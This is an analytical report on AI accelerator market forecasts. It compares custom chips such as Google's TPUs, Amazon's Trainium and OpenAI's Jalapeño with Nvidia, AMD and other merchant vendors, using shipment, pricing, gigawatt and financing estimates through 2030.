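Memory may widen the gap. CRN reports that Broadcom's CEO, Hock Tan, said the company doesn't supply memory to its customers. But SemiAnalysis attributes an 11 percent cut in its forecast of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue to cheaper HBM, which makes sense only if Broadcom's prices include HBM. Tan may have meant the ordinary memory in servers. If Google did buy the HBM itself, Broadcom would receive about $5,300 per Ironwood instead of about $12,000. In a fleet with equal numbers of Ironwoods and GB300s, the TPUs' share of supplier revenue would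 then fall from 22 to 11 percent with no change in the hardware.

Higher prices can also raise custom chips' share of spending. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Gigacycle* forecast that custom-chip volume would grow by more than 50 percent in 2026 while average prices rose by 75 to 100 percent, which would multiply revenue by 2.6 to 3. Some of the price increase pays for faster chips, and some for memory and rack-scale systems.

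A dollar buys about 3.3 times as much peak compute in TPUs as in Nvidia GPUs at 2025 chip prices, or about 1.6 times as much when the cost of the whole system is counted. The table applies both ratios to a range of spending shares.

| Custom share of spending | Custom share of compute, at chip prices | Custom share of compute, at system costs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 29% |
| 25% | 52% | 35% |
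| 35% | 64% | 46% |
| 50% | 77% | 62% |

The chip-price ratio fits the whole market well for 2025. Custom chips supplied about 26 percent of the computing power sold that year, based on the change in Epoch AI's totals, and Bernstein puts their share of spending at 10 percent. Those two shares imply a ratio of 3.2. The ratio for 2030 could be quite different, since it depends on what Nvidia charges by then.

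### If competition cuts Nvidia's margin

If Nvidia's margin fell from 75 to 60 percent, a GPU would sell for 2.5 times its production cost instead of four times, a price cut of 37.5 percent. The effect on custom chips' share would depend on how buyers responded.

Suppose custom chips start with 20 percent of spending, and buyers still buy the same number of each chip. Spending on GPUs falls by 37.5 percent, and the custom share of spending rises from 20 to 29 percent. The custom share of compute stays at 45 percent because the mix of chips has not changed. A forecaster who kept using the old ratio of 3.3 would wrongly conclude that this share had risen to 57 percent.

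If buyers still spend the same amount on each kind of chip, they get 60 percent more GPUs. The custom share of spending stays at 20 percent, but the custom share of compute falls from 45 to 34 percent. Some buyers might also drop custom programs that no longer save enough to justify their fixed costs, which would reduce the custom share of both spending and compute.

Broadcom would probably have to respond. If its margin fell from 60 to 50 percent while Nvidia's fell to 60 percent, and buyers bought the same chips, custom chips' share of spending would rise only to 24 percent. Selling more custom chips already lowers Broadcom's overall gross margin, and Tan has told analysts to look at operating margin instead.

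The size of the effect also depends on Nvidia's current margin, which is disputed. *AI Compute Infrastructure* gives 71.1 percent for the whole company in fiscal 2026, while an analyst at Yole Group put the margin on server GPUs above 85 percent. If Nvidia's margin fell from 85 to 60 percent and buyers bought the same chips, the custom share of spending would rise from 20 to 40 percent.

The more likely response depends on what limits purchases. When chips, memory or electricity are scarce, as in 2026, buyers can't easily get more GPUs even if prices fall, so a price cut would mostly change the shares of spending. SemiAnalysis's concerns about financing suggest that money could be the limit by 2030. In that case, buyers would use the savings to get more GPUs, and lower Nvidia prices would reduce custom chips' share of compute.

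## Checking the forecasts against each company's chip programme

The unit forecasts point to custom chips making up 55 to 68 percent of accelerators shipped in 2030. Outside China, most of those chips would have to come from six programmes whose prospects differ greatly. Google has millions of TPUs in service, while the main public evidence of Anthropic's programme is a reported hire.

The table ranks the programmes by the strength of the evidence. Delivered chips count most, then orders that bind a customer or supplier, then plans. Most of the plans are stated in gigawatts, the power that the chips and the equipment around them will draw.

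| Program | Chips delivered | Binding orders | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | 18% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 | Broadcom supply agreement to 2031, $161 billion of leases by Anthropic | 15 GW for Anthropic in 2027 and 2028 |
| Amazon Trainium | 1.4 million Trainium2 by February 2026 | At least $110 billion from Anthropic, not all for Trainium | Up to 5 GW for Anthropic |
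| Meta MTIA | Hundreds of thousands, mostly slow | 1 GW | 3 GW through 2028 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | First shipments in mid-2026 | 1.3 GW in 2027 | 10 GW by 2029 |
| Microsoft Maia | Undisclosed | None public | No public volume |
| Anthropic's own chip | None | None public | Reported hiring |

### Google's TPU

Google now sells four versions of its eighth-generation TPU. Two are the training and inference chips it announced in April, and the other two are described in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). Vahdat also counts nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told investors in September that Google's TPU sales were twice those of its nearest hyperscaler rival, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). Parekh reports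 that Alphabet said in October that TPU systems had contributed meaningfully to Google Cloud's 103 percent revenue growth, but none of these statements includes a chip count.

Google's agreement with Broadcom is more useful to a forecaster. It covers several generations of TPU on 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer manufacturing processes, according to 李. On Broadcom's earnings call of September 2, Hock Tan said the company planned to deliver tens of billions of dollars' worth of TPUs a year under the agreement. Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the call, also gives Tan's expectations for Broadcom's other large customers:

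| Customer and chip | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, TPU | 1 GW | 5 GW | 10 GW |
| OpenAI, Jalapeño and successor | First shipments | 1.3 GW | Over 5 GW |
| Meta, MTIA | First shipments of a new chip | 3 GW in total through 2028 | |

Tan expects Anthropic to become Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer in 2027 and OpenAI to be the second largest in 2028. Google would therefore spend less with Broadcom than Anthropic does in 2027, and less than either Anthropic or OpenAI in 2028. If Google and Anthropic pay similar prices, more than half the TPUs that Broadcom ships in 2027 would go to Anthropic. TPU shipments therefore depend largely on how much Anthropic can afford.

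Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus discloses commitments to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. The money is due only as the cloud companies deliver. Anthropic has also signed five-year leases on TPU systems through Broadcom for $161.2 billion, according to Parekh, and estimates that it could spend another $125 to 150 billion on TPU computing between 2028 and 2031. Forlini puts the lease payments at $125.2 billion, but that figure excludes interest, which probably explains most of the difference from Parekh's.

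These sums give a rough check on Broadcom's gigawatt forecast. In June, Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone raised $35 billion for Anthropic's first gigawatt. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a separate company borrows the money, buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. At $35 billion per gigawatt, the $161.2 billion of leases would cover 4.6 gigawatts, or 3.6 without the interest. Either figure is most of the 5 gigawatts Tan expects in 2027.

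The 10 gigawatts for 2028 are much less well supported. Adding the Google contract and the top of Anthropic's estimate for 2028 to 2031 brings the total to about $430 billion, enough for roughly 12 of the 16 gigawatts that Tan expects Anthropic to receive by the end of 2028. Even 12 is generous, because the Google contract also pays for buildings and electricity, and the filing gives no separate figure for TPUs. Tan said Broadcom has "line of sight" to the 2028 figure, which in sales means that a company expects the business but may not yet have it under contract.

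Broadcom's revenue outlook also allows for delay. Tan expects to ship about $350 billion of AI chips in two years but said this didn't necessarily mean all 30 gigawatts would be deployed in that time, CRN reports. Spread over 30 gigawatts, $350 billion is under $12 billion per gigawatt, a third of what lenders provided for Anthropic's first gigawatt. Some of the lenders' money presumably buys equipment that Broadcom doesn't make, but if half of it went to Broadcom, $350 billion would cover only 20 gigawatts.

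Estimates that add up announcements can therefore exceed the capacity under contract. 22V Research (2026) pieced together Anthropic's deals for all kinds of chips and concluded that Anthropic's capacity would grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to over 30 by the end of the decade. The firm acknowledges that the timing in its estimate could be imprecise.

The main delay so far is at MediaTek, Google's second design partner. Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i between May and early August. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, said the 8i was ahead of MediaTek's training chip, the 8t, even though work on the 8t started earlier. Tan was talking about a competitor, but Counterpoint Research had also reported in January that MediaTek was about a year late. The 8t also matters for sales outside Google, since Oracle plans to offer both chips in 2027.

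TPUs will meet the high forecasts for 2030 only if Anthropic turns its estimate for 2028 to 2031 into orders and Google either finds other buyers on a similar scale or uses far more TPUs itself. Google has the money to buy more. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 and expects a significant increase in 2027. But its free cash flow was negative that quarter, and its shares fell more than 10 percent after the results (Parekh).

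### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon's program has the second-largest number of chips in service, and its dependence on Anthropic is even more visible. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 at Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana at the end of 2025. At 0.66 H100-equivalents per chip, that is about 760,000 chips, more than half of the 1.4 million that Amazon said it had received by February.

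Production of the next chip, Trainium3, was starting to ramp up in October 2026, according to DIGITIMES. Amazon and Anthropic aimed to have 1 gigawatt of Trainium running in 2026. Under their April agreement, Anthropic will spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, covering Trainium and up to 5 gigawatts of capacity (Augment). Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic at the same time and will add up to $20 billion if Anthropic meets commercial milestones.

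The contract lasts ten years, long enough to include several successors to Trainium3, so it gives Amazon a reason to keep designing them. But its $110 billion minimum averages only $11 billion a year, compared with $32 billion a year for the TPU leases. The whole agreement covers at most 5 gigawatts, and Broadcom expects to supply Anthropic with that much TPU capacity in 2027 alone.

Anthropic still called Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner when it announced its expanded TPU agreement in April. But Anthropic's software can move work between several kinds of chip, so Amazon has to compete for Anthropic's extra spending with each new generation of chips.

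To keep its share of custom chips through 2030, Amazon would need to find a second customer of Anthropic's size or use Trainium much more in its own services. OpenAI is one candidate. It signed a cloud deal with Amazon in February 2026 (Epoch AI), and Parekh lists Amazon's chips among those OpenAI uses.

### Meta's MTIA

Meta has already deployed many MTIA chips, but its newer ones are behind schedule. In April 2026, TrendForce slightly lowered its estimate of custom chips' share of AI servers because these delays had increased demand for GPUs. In that forecast, GPUs still accounted for more than 70 percent of server shipments.

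The program was moving again by autumn. Broadcom expected to begin production shipments of an MTIA chip for inference and recommendation in the quarter that ended around the start of November, and to deliver three generations by the end of 2027. On the previous call, in June, Tan said Broadcom had received Meta's order for the first gigawatt, including networking, and would start delivering it in the second half of 2027, according to a transcript on moomoo. The other 2 gigawatts, which Broadcom expects by the end of 2028, are only planned.

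Three generations in little more than a year is a demanding schedule for a program that has just run late. Even if Meta meets it, the 3 gigawatts would be a fifth of what Broadcom expects to supply to Anthropic in 2027 and 2028. MTIA could fail without much effect on the total for custom chips, particularly because Meta now runs TPUs in its own data centers and could buy more of them. For MTIA to matter in 2030, Meta would have to place several more orders as large as the first and use the chips for its main language models.

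### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI's program is newer than Meta's, but its plans are larger. In 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced an agreement for 10 gigawatts by 2029. In June, Tan described 1.3 gigawatts of that in 2027 as a contractual commitment. Broadcom shipped the first Jalapeño chips in its fiscal quarter that ended in early August.

That commitment will cover only a small part of OpenAI's needs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2025 and expected to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, Jalapeño would account for about 11 percent of that capacity.

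The larger volumes depend on a chip that OpenAI hasn't yet tested. In early September, its second-generation design was approaching tape-out, when the finished design is sent to the factory. Broadcom expects OpenAI to deploy more than 5 gigawatts of the two generations in 2028, which would leave up to 3.7 gigawatts for 2029. A serious fault in the second chip could delay much of this by a year or more.

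Tan said that Jalapeño outperforms Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems in inference and can run leading models at half the cost of a GPU. His company, Broadcom, sells the chip, and the comparison may not hold for other users because OpenAI helped tune the chip for its own models. OpenAI's purchasing plans are better evidence of its view of the alternatives. It has agreed to buy Jalapeño in quantity, but it also plans to buy Google's TPUs and has advertised for an engineer to lead the optimization of its best models for them (Parekh). If Jalapeño is delayed, OpenAI could replace some of the lost volume with TPUs, which also count toward the custom total.

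Financing may be harder than the engineering. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone aim to fund more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. By early September they had completed only one deal, for $35 billion. At the same cost per gigawatt, the full plan would take about $700 billion. Broadcom says it may guarantee part of the equipment's residual value where lenders require it. It would then cover some of the lenders' loss if an AI company stopped paying and the used chips sold for less than expected. SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026) reports Tan's argument that supporting these customers makes economic sense for Broadcom. But if AI revenue disappointed, Broadcom would lose sales and might also have to pay out on its guarantees.

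### Microsoft's Maia and Anthropic's own chip

Microsoft hasn't published a volume for Maia or named a large outside customer. 李 reports that JPMorgan lists the chip among Marvell's custom projects that are moving from early deployment to larger-scale production. Even if Microsoft received twice the 330,000 custom chips that DIGITIMES forecast for 2026, Maia would make up only 2.5 percent of the accelerators expected in 2027.

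The $44.9 billion that Anthropic owes Microsoft grew out of a November 2025 deal in which Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud, while Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The money is not an order for Maia, and Nvidia's part in the deal suggests that much of it will go to Nvidia's GPUs. Maia would need a public order of a gigawatt or more before a forecaster could reasonably give it a large share in 2030.

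Anthropic may also design a chip. In August 2026, the Chinese financial site that carries 李's article reported in a headline that Anthropic had hired the founder of Google's TPU business for the effort. OpenAI and Broadcom announced their agreement in 2025 and don't expect to deploy more than 5 gigawatts in a year until 2028. If Anthropic takes roughly as long from the reported hire, it would deploy large volumes in 2029 at the earliest.

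Even a successful Anthropic chip would probably have little effect on custom chips' share of AI compute. Anthropic already buys mostly TPUs and Trainium, so its own chip would mainly replace other custom chips, and adding it to existing TPU forecasts would count the same demand twice. The chip could still hurt Google and Amazon badly.

### Nvidia's response

Nvidia's total revenue rose 103 percent to $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October, and Broadcom's AI revenue rose 221 percent in its latest reported quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Revenue Climbs 103% to $115.8 Billion; Broadcom AI Revenue Jumps 221%* (2026). Broadcom's next results, due on December 9, will show whether it met its forecast for the quarter.

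Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, has arrived roughly on time. In March, TrendForce expected Nvidia to start shipping the chips around the third quarter of 2026 and racks toward the end of it, and in October DIGITIMES said Rubin was starting to ramp up. TPU v8 and Trainium3 are ramping up at the same time, so Google's chips in 2027 will mostly compete with Rubin. Tan claims only that the TPU 8i is at least comparable to Rubin.

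Nvidia sells Rubin as part of a complete system of seven chips in five kinds of rack. A company that designs only an accelerator still needs processors, switches and software to connect thousands of chips. Google has built all of these over a decade, and Broadcom can supply the networking for other companies. Smaller chip programmes have more trouble matching Nvidia's finished racks, and customers without a chip programme have little reason to build their own.

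Nvidia can expand production of its Groq-based inference chip without taking scarce TSMC wafers or memory from its GPUs, because Samsung makes the chip and it needs no HBM. The current version was due to ship in the second half of 2026. Nvidia plans a faster version, the LP40, alongside Feynman, the GPU generation after Rubin.

These chips could also distort unit forecasts. A full rack holds about 256 of them, judging by its memory capacity. If Nvidia shipped 10,000 such racks in 2027, counting every chip would add 2.56 million units. That would lower the custom share in DIGITIMES's forecast from 59 to 54 percent, even if TPU purchases hadn't fallen. It isn't clear whether DIGITIMES already includes these chips.

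As the largest buyer, Nvidia would normally have an advantage in reserving scarce parts, but Broadcom says it has secured its own supply through fiscal 2028, and it will open a substrate plant in Singapore in fiscal 2027. Nvidia is considering versions of Rubin Ultra, a later Rubin chip, with different amounts of HBM (DIGITIMES). Using less memory per chip would let Nvidia ship more GPUs from the same memory supply, though each would perform somewhat worse.

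Nvidia also helps customers finance their purchases. In August 2026, it agreed to provide more than $100 billion of credit support for an OpenAI data center in Ohio that will use only Nvidia's chips. Jensen Huang wrote that OpenAI had committed to spend about $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030 (Parekh). Spread evenly, that is about $135 billion a year, nearly a third of Nvidia's current data-center sales. OpenAI will therefore probably still rely mainly on Nvidia even if Jalapeño succeeds.

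Such support can delay a customer's move to other chips without preventing it. After OpenAI began renting TPUs in 2025, it reached a new agreement with Nvidia and said it had no current plans to use TPUs. Sixteen months later, it planned to buy them. Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic, whose largest commitments are still for TPUs.

Nvidia's strongest advantage may be that so many companies already own its GPUs. Anthropic needed more capacity quickly in 2026 and agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia-based computing from SpaceX through 2029 (Forlini). One deal covered the entire Colossus 1 data center, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s (Epoch AI). No other company had a comparable stock of TPUs or Trainium chips to rent out. A customer that runs its models on several kinds of chip can take whatever is available, which helps custom chips when Google has spare capacity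 and Nvidia when it doesn't.

### How much of the forecast rests on Google

DIGITIMES forecasts that custom chips will make up 59 percent of shipments in 2027, with Google's TPUs alone making up 31 percent of all shipments. It expects custom chip shipments to rise by 8.0 million from 2026, and Google accounts for 4.6 million of that increase. If Google's TPU shipments stayed at their 2026 level and every other company met its forecast, the custom share would be 50 percent.

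The dependence on Google is greater when measured in computing power, because many of the other custom chips are slower than its TPUs. Google had about three-quarters of the custom computing power that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025. If the other custom chips shipped in 2027 average half the speed of a TPU, Google would supply 69 percent of that year's custom computing power, compared with 52 percent of the custom chips.

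If Google ships 6.0 million TPUs instead of the 8.0 million that DIGITIMES expects, the effect on shares of AI compute will depend on whether other companies can use the parts and data-center space that Google leaves free.

| 2027 shipments, in millions | DIGITIMES forecast | Shortfall, no replacement | Shortfall, Nvidia replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 8.01 | 6.01 | 6.01 |
| Other custom chips | 7.25 | 7.25 | 7.25 |
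| Nvidia | 9.10 | 9.10 | 11.10 |
| Other GPUs | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Total | 25.95 | 23.95 | 25.95 |
| Custom share | 59% | 55% | 51% |

Custom chips would keep a majority in both cases. If Nvidia replaced every missing TPU, Google's shortfall would have to reach 29 percent before the custom share fell to half. If no one replaced them, the shortfall would have to reach 57 percent. If Amazon or another custom-chip company filled the gap, the custom share would stay at 59 percent.

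The cause of the shortfall would probably decide which case applies. A shortage of HBM or substrates would leave little for anyone else to use, so the share would be closer to 55 percent. If MediaTek's chip were late, Nvidia could perhaps take some of that chip's packaging capacity at TSMC. Customers would buy GPUs instead, as they did when Meta's chips were late, and the share would be closer to 51 percent.

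A shortfall of a quarter is well within the range consistent with Broadcom's own outlook. The outlook implies about $84 billion of custom-chip revenue in fiscal 2027. The figure for the calendar year is higher, at roughly $94 billion, because it ends two months later and sales are doubling annually. OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts would account for about $11 billion of the calendar-year revenue if Broadcom earns the same amount per gigawatt from every customer. The remaining $83 billion would buy 6.9 million TPUs at Ironwood's price of about $12,000 each. The TPU 8i has more memory, and if that raised the average price by a fifth, the same money would buy only 5.8 million.

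MediaTek would then have to supply 1.1 to 2.2 million TPUs in 2027 for Google to reach DIGITIMES's figure, and more once Broadcom's sales to Meta and other customers are subtracted. That is a lot to expect of a supplier whose first TPU is already late. But Tan said Broadcom would raise its outlook if it could secure more supply. The 8 million figure is possible, but 6 to 7 million seems more likely.

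The other companies can't easily make up the difference, because DIGITIMES already expects their combined shipments to rise by 90 percent, from 3.8 million to 7.25 million. If each Jalapeño needs 1.5 kilowatts, including the equipment around it, OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 would amount to about 870,000 chips, a quarter of that increase. Meta's first gigawatt doesn't start arriving until the second half of that year, and Microsoft has announced no large order. Most of the remaining increase would have to come from Amazon and from Chinese companies that design their own chips.

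A shortfall in 2027 would also lower any 2030 forecast that starts from the 2027 figure. The 68 percent at the top of the 2030 range starts from 59 percent in 2027. If the 2027 figure were 55 or 51 percent instead, the same growth after 2027 would give 65 or 61 percent, respectively.

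## Placing AMD and other merchant vendors

Besides Nvidia, merchant vendors include AMD, Huawei and several smaller companies, which could also fill the gap if Google ships fewer TPUs than planned. Forecasts that split the market in two don't show these vendors' shares separately. A forecast of GPUs against custom chips combines AMD with Nvidia. If GPUs take 75 to 80 percent of the market in 2030, as AMD expects, and AMD takes 10 percent, Nvidia will have only 65 to 70 percent. Comparing Nvidia with everyone else instead groups AMD's GPUs with custom chips.

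DIGITIMES forecasts that custom chips will make up 59 percent of the total in 2027 and Nvidia's GPUs 35 percent, which leaves 6 percent, or 1.59 million chips. Counting these as custom would raise the custom share to 65 percent. AMD probably sells most of the 1.59 million, though its known plans for 2027 account for only about half of them.

### AMD's gigawatt agreements

AMD's newest Instinct GPU, the MI455X, goes into Helios, a rack system that competes with Nvidia's NVL72. Each Helios rack holds 72 GPUs and 18 CPUs. AMD (2026) plans to follow the MI455X with the MI500 series in 2027 and the MI600 series in 2028.

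Three AI companies have agreed to deploy up to 14 gigawatts of these GPUs:

| Customer | Announced | Maximum | First gigawatt | What AMD gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 GW | Binding, online from late 2026 | Warrant for up to 160 million shares |
| Meta | February 2026 | 6 GW | Shipments from the second half of 2026 | Warrant for up to 160 million shares |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | 2 GW | Deployment from the first half of 2027 | Investment of up to $5 billion |

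OpenAI has a binding commitment to buy only the first gigawatt, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025). To encourage it to buy the rest, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages, the first when AMD delivers one gigawatt and the last when OpenAI has bought six gigawatts and AMD's share price has reached $600. OpenAI loses any shares it hasn't earned by October 5, 2030, so it has a reason to finish buying before then.

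At $600 a share, the full warrant would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects Meta to spend "double-digit billions" of dollars per gigawatt, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026). If OpenAI pays a similar price, the shares could offset much or even all of its spending. That depends on AMD's share price, which was about $470 in early August.

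Meta's first gigawatt of AMD GPUs will use a version that AMD is customizing for Meta's workloads (AMD, 2026). AMD designs and sells the chip, so it still counts as a merchant GPU, although Meta is the only buyer. Classifying it as custom would shift about 290,000 chips, or one percentage point of DIGITIMES's total for 2027, from merchant to custom.

### Converting a gigawatt into chips

OpenAI's binding gigawatt works out as follows:

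1. Schneider Electric's reference design allows 246 kilowatts for each Helios rack, according to Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale*. One gigawatt can power about 4,070 such racks.
2. At 72 GPUs per rack, that is 293,000 GPUs.
3. AMD rates the MI455X at 20.1 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, 10.2 times as many as an H100. The gigawatt therefore supplies about 3.0 million H100e.

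The calculation assumes that the racks get the whole gigawatt and draw their maximum design power, and that AMD's rating is for dense operations. If cooling and other building equipment took a sixth of the power, the result would be 244,000 GPUs and 2.5 million H100e. Even that is twice the computing power of all the AMD GPUs in Epoch AI's count at the end of 2025. Multiplying these figures by six would not give a good estimate for the full agreement, because later deliveries will use newer GPUs.

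An analyst on AMD's November earnings call put planned 2027 deployments of its GPUs at roughly 3 gigawatts, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). Su replied that AMD knew which data centers the GPUs would go to. Three gigawatts would be about 880,000 GPUs, or 3.4 percent of the accelerators DIGITIMES expects that year. The other 700,000 chips in the remainder could be older Instinct models or GPUs from other vendors, or DIGITIMES may expect AMD to ship more.

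AMD's share of computing power would be higher than its 3.4 percent share of units, because one MI455X has about three times the peak speed of a TPU 8t. Suppose Google's 8 million TPUs all match the 8t and other custom chips average half its speed. AMD would then supply 13 percent of the year's peak computing power if all of Nvidia's GPUs were GB300s, or 6 percent if they were all Rubins as fast as the MI455X. Custom chips, which make up 59 percent of units, would supply 54 percent of computing power in the first case and 27 percent in the second.

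### What AMD has delivered so far

AMD began shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter of 2026, and Su said that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks online (Kovar). Other accounts describe a slower rollout. The Next Web's *AMD’s Helios puts 72 GPUs and 31 terabytes of HBM4* dates the start of mass production to the second quarter of 2027. A Reuters report cited by 박 (2026) in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* describes Meta as testing early systems.

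AMD's sales forecast suggests that deliveries have started on time but are still small. AMD had $16.6 billion in data-center revenue in 2025 and expects to more than double that in 2026. The first three quarters brought in about $21 billion, which leaves a little over $12 billion for the fourth. AMD expects AI revenue to pass server-processor revenue that quarter, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), so AI should bring in just over $6 billion. At $10 billion per gigawatt, the lowest price that "double-digit billions" can mean, that buys 0.6 gigawatts. OpenAI and Meta will therefore receive most of their first two gigawatts in 2027 or later.

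### Huawei and Cambricon

Chinese merchant chips complicate unit counts more than AMD's do. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its Siyuan 590 and reportedly aims for 500,000 AI chips in 2026. DIGITIMES's figures for 2026 leave only 840,000 GPUs for all vendors other than Nvidia. Huawei's 2025 volume alone would account for nearly all of those, leaving almost none for AMD, so DIGITIMES probably either counts most Chinese merchant chips as custom or leaves them out.

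The table shows how each possibility would change its 2027 forecast, assuming Huawei matches its 2025 sales and Cambricon meets its 2026 target, for a total of 1.3 million chips.

| | Custom share | Merchant share without Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES forecast | 59% | 6% |
| If it left the Chinese chips out | 56% | 11% |
| If it counted them as custom | 54% | 11% |

Other counts can miss these chips because of where companies make or sell them. Cambricon uses the Chinese foundry SMIC, so a forecast based on TSMC's packaging capacity would leave it out. Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership assign all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers because Epoch has found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. A forecast of the market open to American vendors could therefore reasonably exclude Huawei, but a forecast of the world's AI compute has to include it.

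The choice matters less for computing power. Huawei's 800,000 chips were equivalent to 530,000 H100e, and 500,000 Siyuan 590s would add 130,000. Together they would supply less than a quarter as much computing power as one gigawatt of AMD chips, though newer Chinese chips will be faster.

Huawei's production is also uncertain. The US Commerce Department put it at only 200,000 Ascend chips for 2025, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely in China. Huawei had relied on TSMC for processor dies and on imported HBM until export controls tightened. US export decisions also affect Huawei's competitors. AMD sold about $390 million of its China-specific MI308 GPU there in the last quarter of 2025, after controls blocked it earlier that year.

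### Cerebras, Intel and Qualcomm

Cerebras makes processors from almost an entire silicon wafer, which lets them generate answers with very little delay. It has signed a major contract with OpenAI, but Epoch AI found little information about its revenue or shipments. Its chips are so large that a unit count would give Cerebras almost no share even with that contract, so a forecaster would need to count its computing power. AMD and Cerebras are combining their systems for fast inference. CRN's *AMD Q2 Earnings* reports that AMD CEO Lisa Su expected the joint service to be available in Cerebras's cloud in the last quarter of 2026.

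Intel once expected to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each rated about as fast as an H100. Even if Intel had reached that target, Gaudi would have supplied only about 2 percent of the computing power sold that year, and the inventory write-off suggests that Intel fell well short.

Qualcomm, best known for phone processors, also sells inference accelerators for data centers. Epoch AI doesn't name it among the smaller vendors it describes, and reasons that any vendor as large as AMD in AI chips would have attracted more notice. A 2030 forecast should leave a small share for Qualcomm and other small vendors, but none of them yet has a public record that would justify several percent on its own.

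Some of the smaller merchant designs may also end up inside the larger vendors' products, as Groq's did at Nvidia. AMD has agreed to buy Taalas, another designer of low-latency inference chips.

### Whether AMD can gain from both sides

AMD could take sales from Nvidia by offering similar hardware with fewer restrictions. AMD's Helios rack uses open networking standards, so customers can change switches, and eventually accelerators, without replacing the whole rack design, according to Futurum Group's *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72*. The MI455X has 432 gigabytes of HBM to Rubin's 288 and matches Rubin's GPU-to-GPU link speed, though StorageReview found that Nvidia still has a much faster link between GPU and CPU.

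AMD says Helios generates up to 30 percent more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks. That figure comes from AMD's own performance estimates and projected rental prices, so it is weaker evidence than results from an open benchmark such as InferenceX. AMD's previous GPU, the MI355X, trailed Google's Ironwood on that benchmark.

AMD could also win business from custom chips because its customers don't have to pay for a design that may arrive late, as Meta's newer MTIA chips did. Meta can now get an AMD GPU adapted to its workloads.

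Software used to be a major obstacle for AMD, but AI coding agents are making it easier to move models between chips. Su said one Anthropic engineer used Claude to get the company's latest model running on MI355X racks in a weekend (东方财富网). But the same tools can also move a model to a TPU or Trainium, so they weaken Nvidia's software advantage without necessarily favoring AMD.

The main argument against a large gain is that AMD's best customers all have access to custom chips. Anthropic, for example, will only begin deploying its first gigawatt of AMD GPUs in 2027, the same year Broadcom expects to supply it with 5 gigawatts of TPUs. Such customers can use AMD to negotiate lower prices from other suppliers without buying much more from AMD than they have committed to.

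AMD is also paying to win customers. Besides the warrants and its planned investment in Anthropic, it bought $1 billion of Meta's shares, according to Wheatley's (2026) *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*. Nvidia has much more money for such deals.

A weak product could quickly undo AMD's progress. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct's share of AMD's data-center revenue fell from nearly half in late 2024 to about 30 percent in the second quarter of 2025. Export controls caused part of the fall, but customers also showed little interest in the MI325X, which competed with Nvidia's B200. Sales recovered with the next series.

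Memory could limit AMD more than Nvidia, because each MI455X uses 50 percent more HBM than a Rubin. Su says AMD has secured memory for 2027 and can offer GPUs with less memory to customers who don't need as much (CRN).

### A range for 2030

AMD's targets from November 2025 give a high estimate of its 2030 market share. The company aimed to increase AI revenue by more than 80 percent a year over three to five years and saw a clear path to a double-digit market share, according to Quartr's *AMD (AMD) Financial Analyst Day 2025 summary*. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, extended to the end of the year, put AMD's AI revenue at about $7 billion in 2025. Five years of 80 percent growth would raise it to roughly $134 billion in 2030, or about 10 percent of the $1.4 trillion accelerator market projected in AMD's *Advancing AI 2026* (2026).

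AMD is ahead of that pace. It expects total revenue to rise by more than 80 percent in 2027, to about $94 billion, with at least 80 percent of that coming from data centers. Server-processor sales should double. If AI makes up 40 to 50 percent of data-center revenue in 2026, those figures leave $35 to 42 billion for AI in 2027. AI revenue would then need to grow only 47 to 56 percent a year to reach $134 billion by 2030. AMD expects the whole market to grow at about the lower of those rates.

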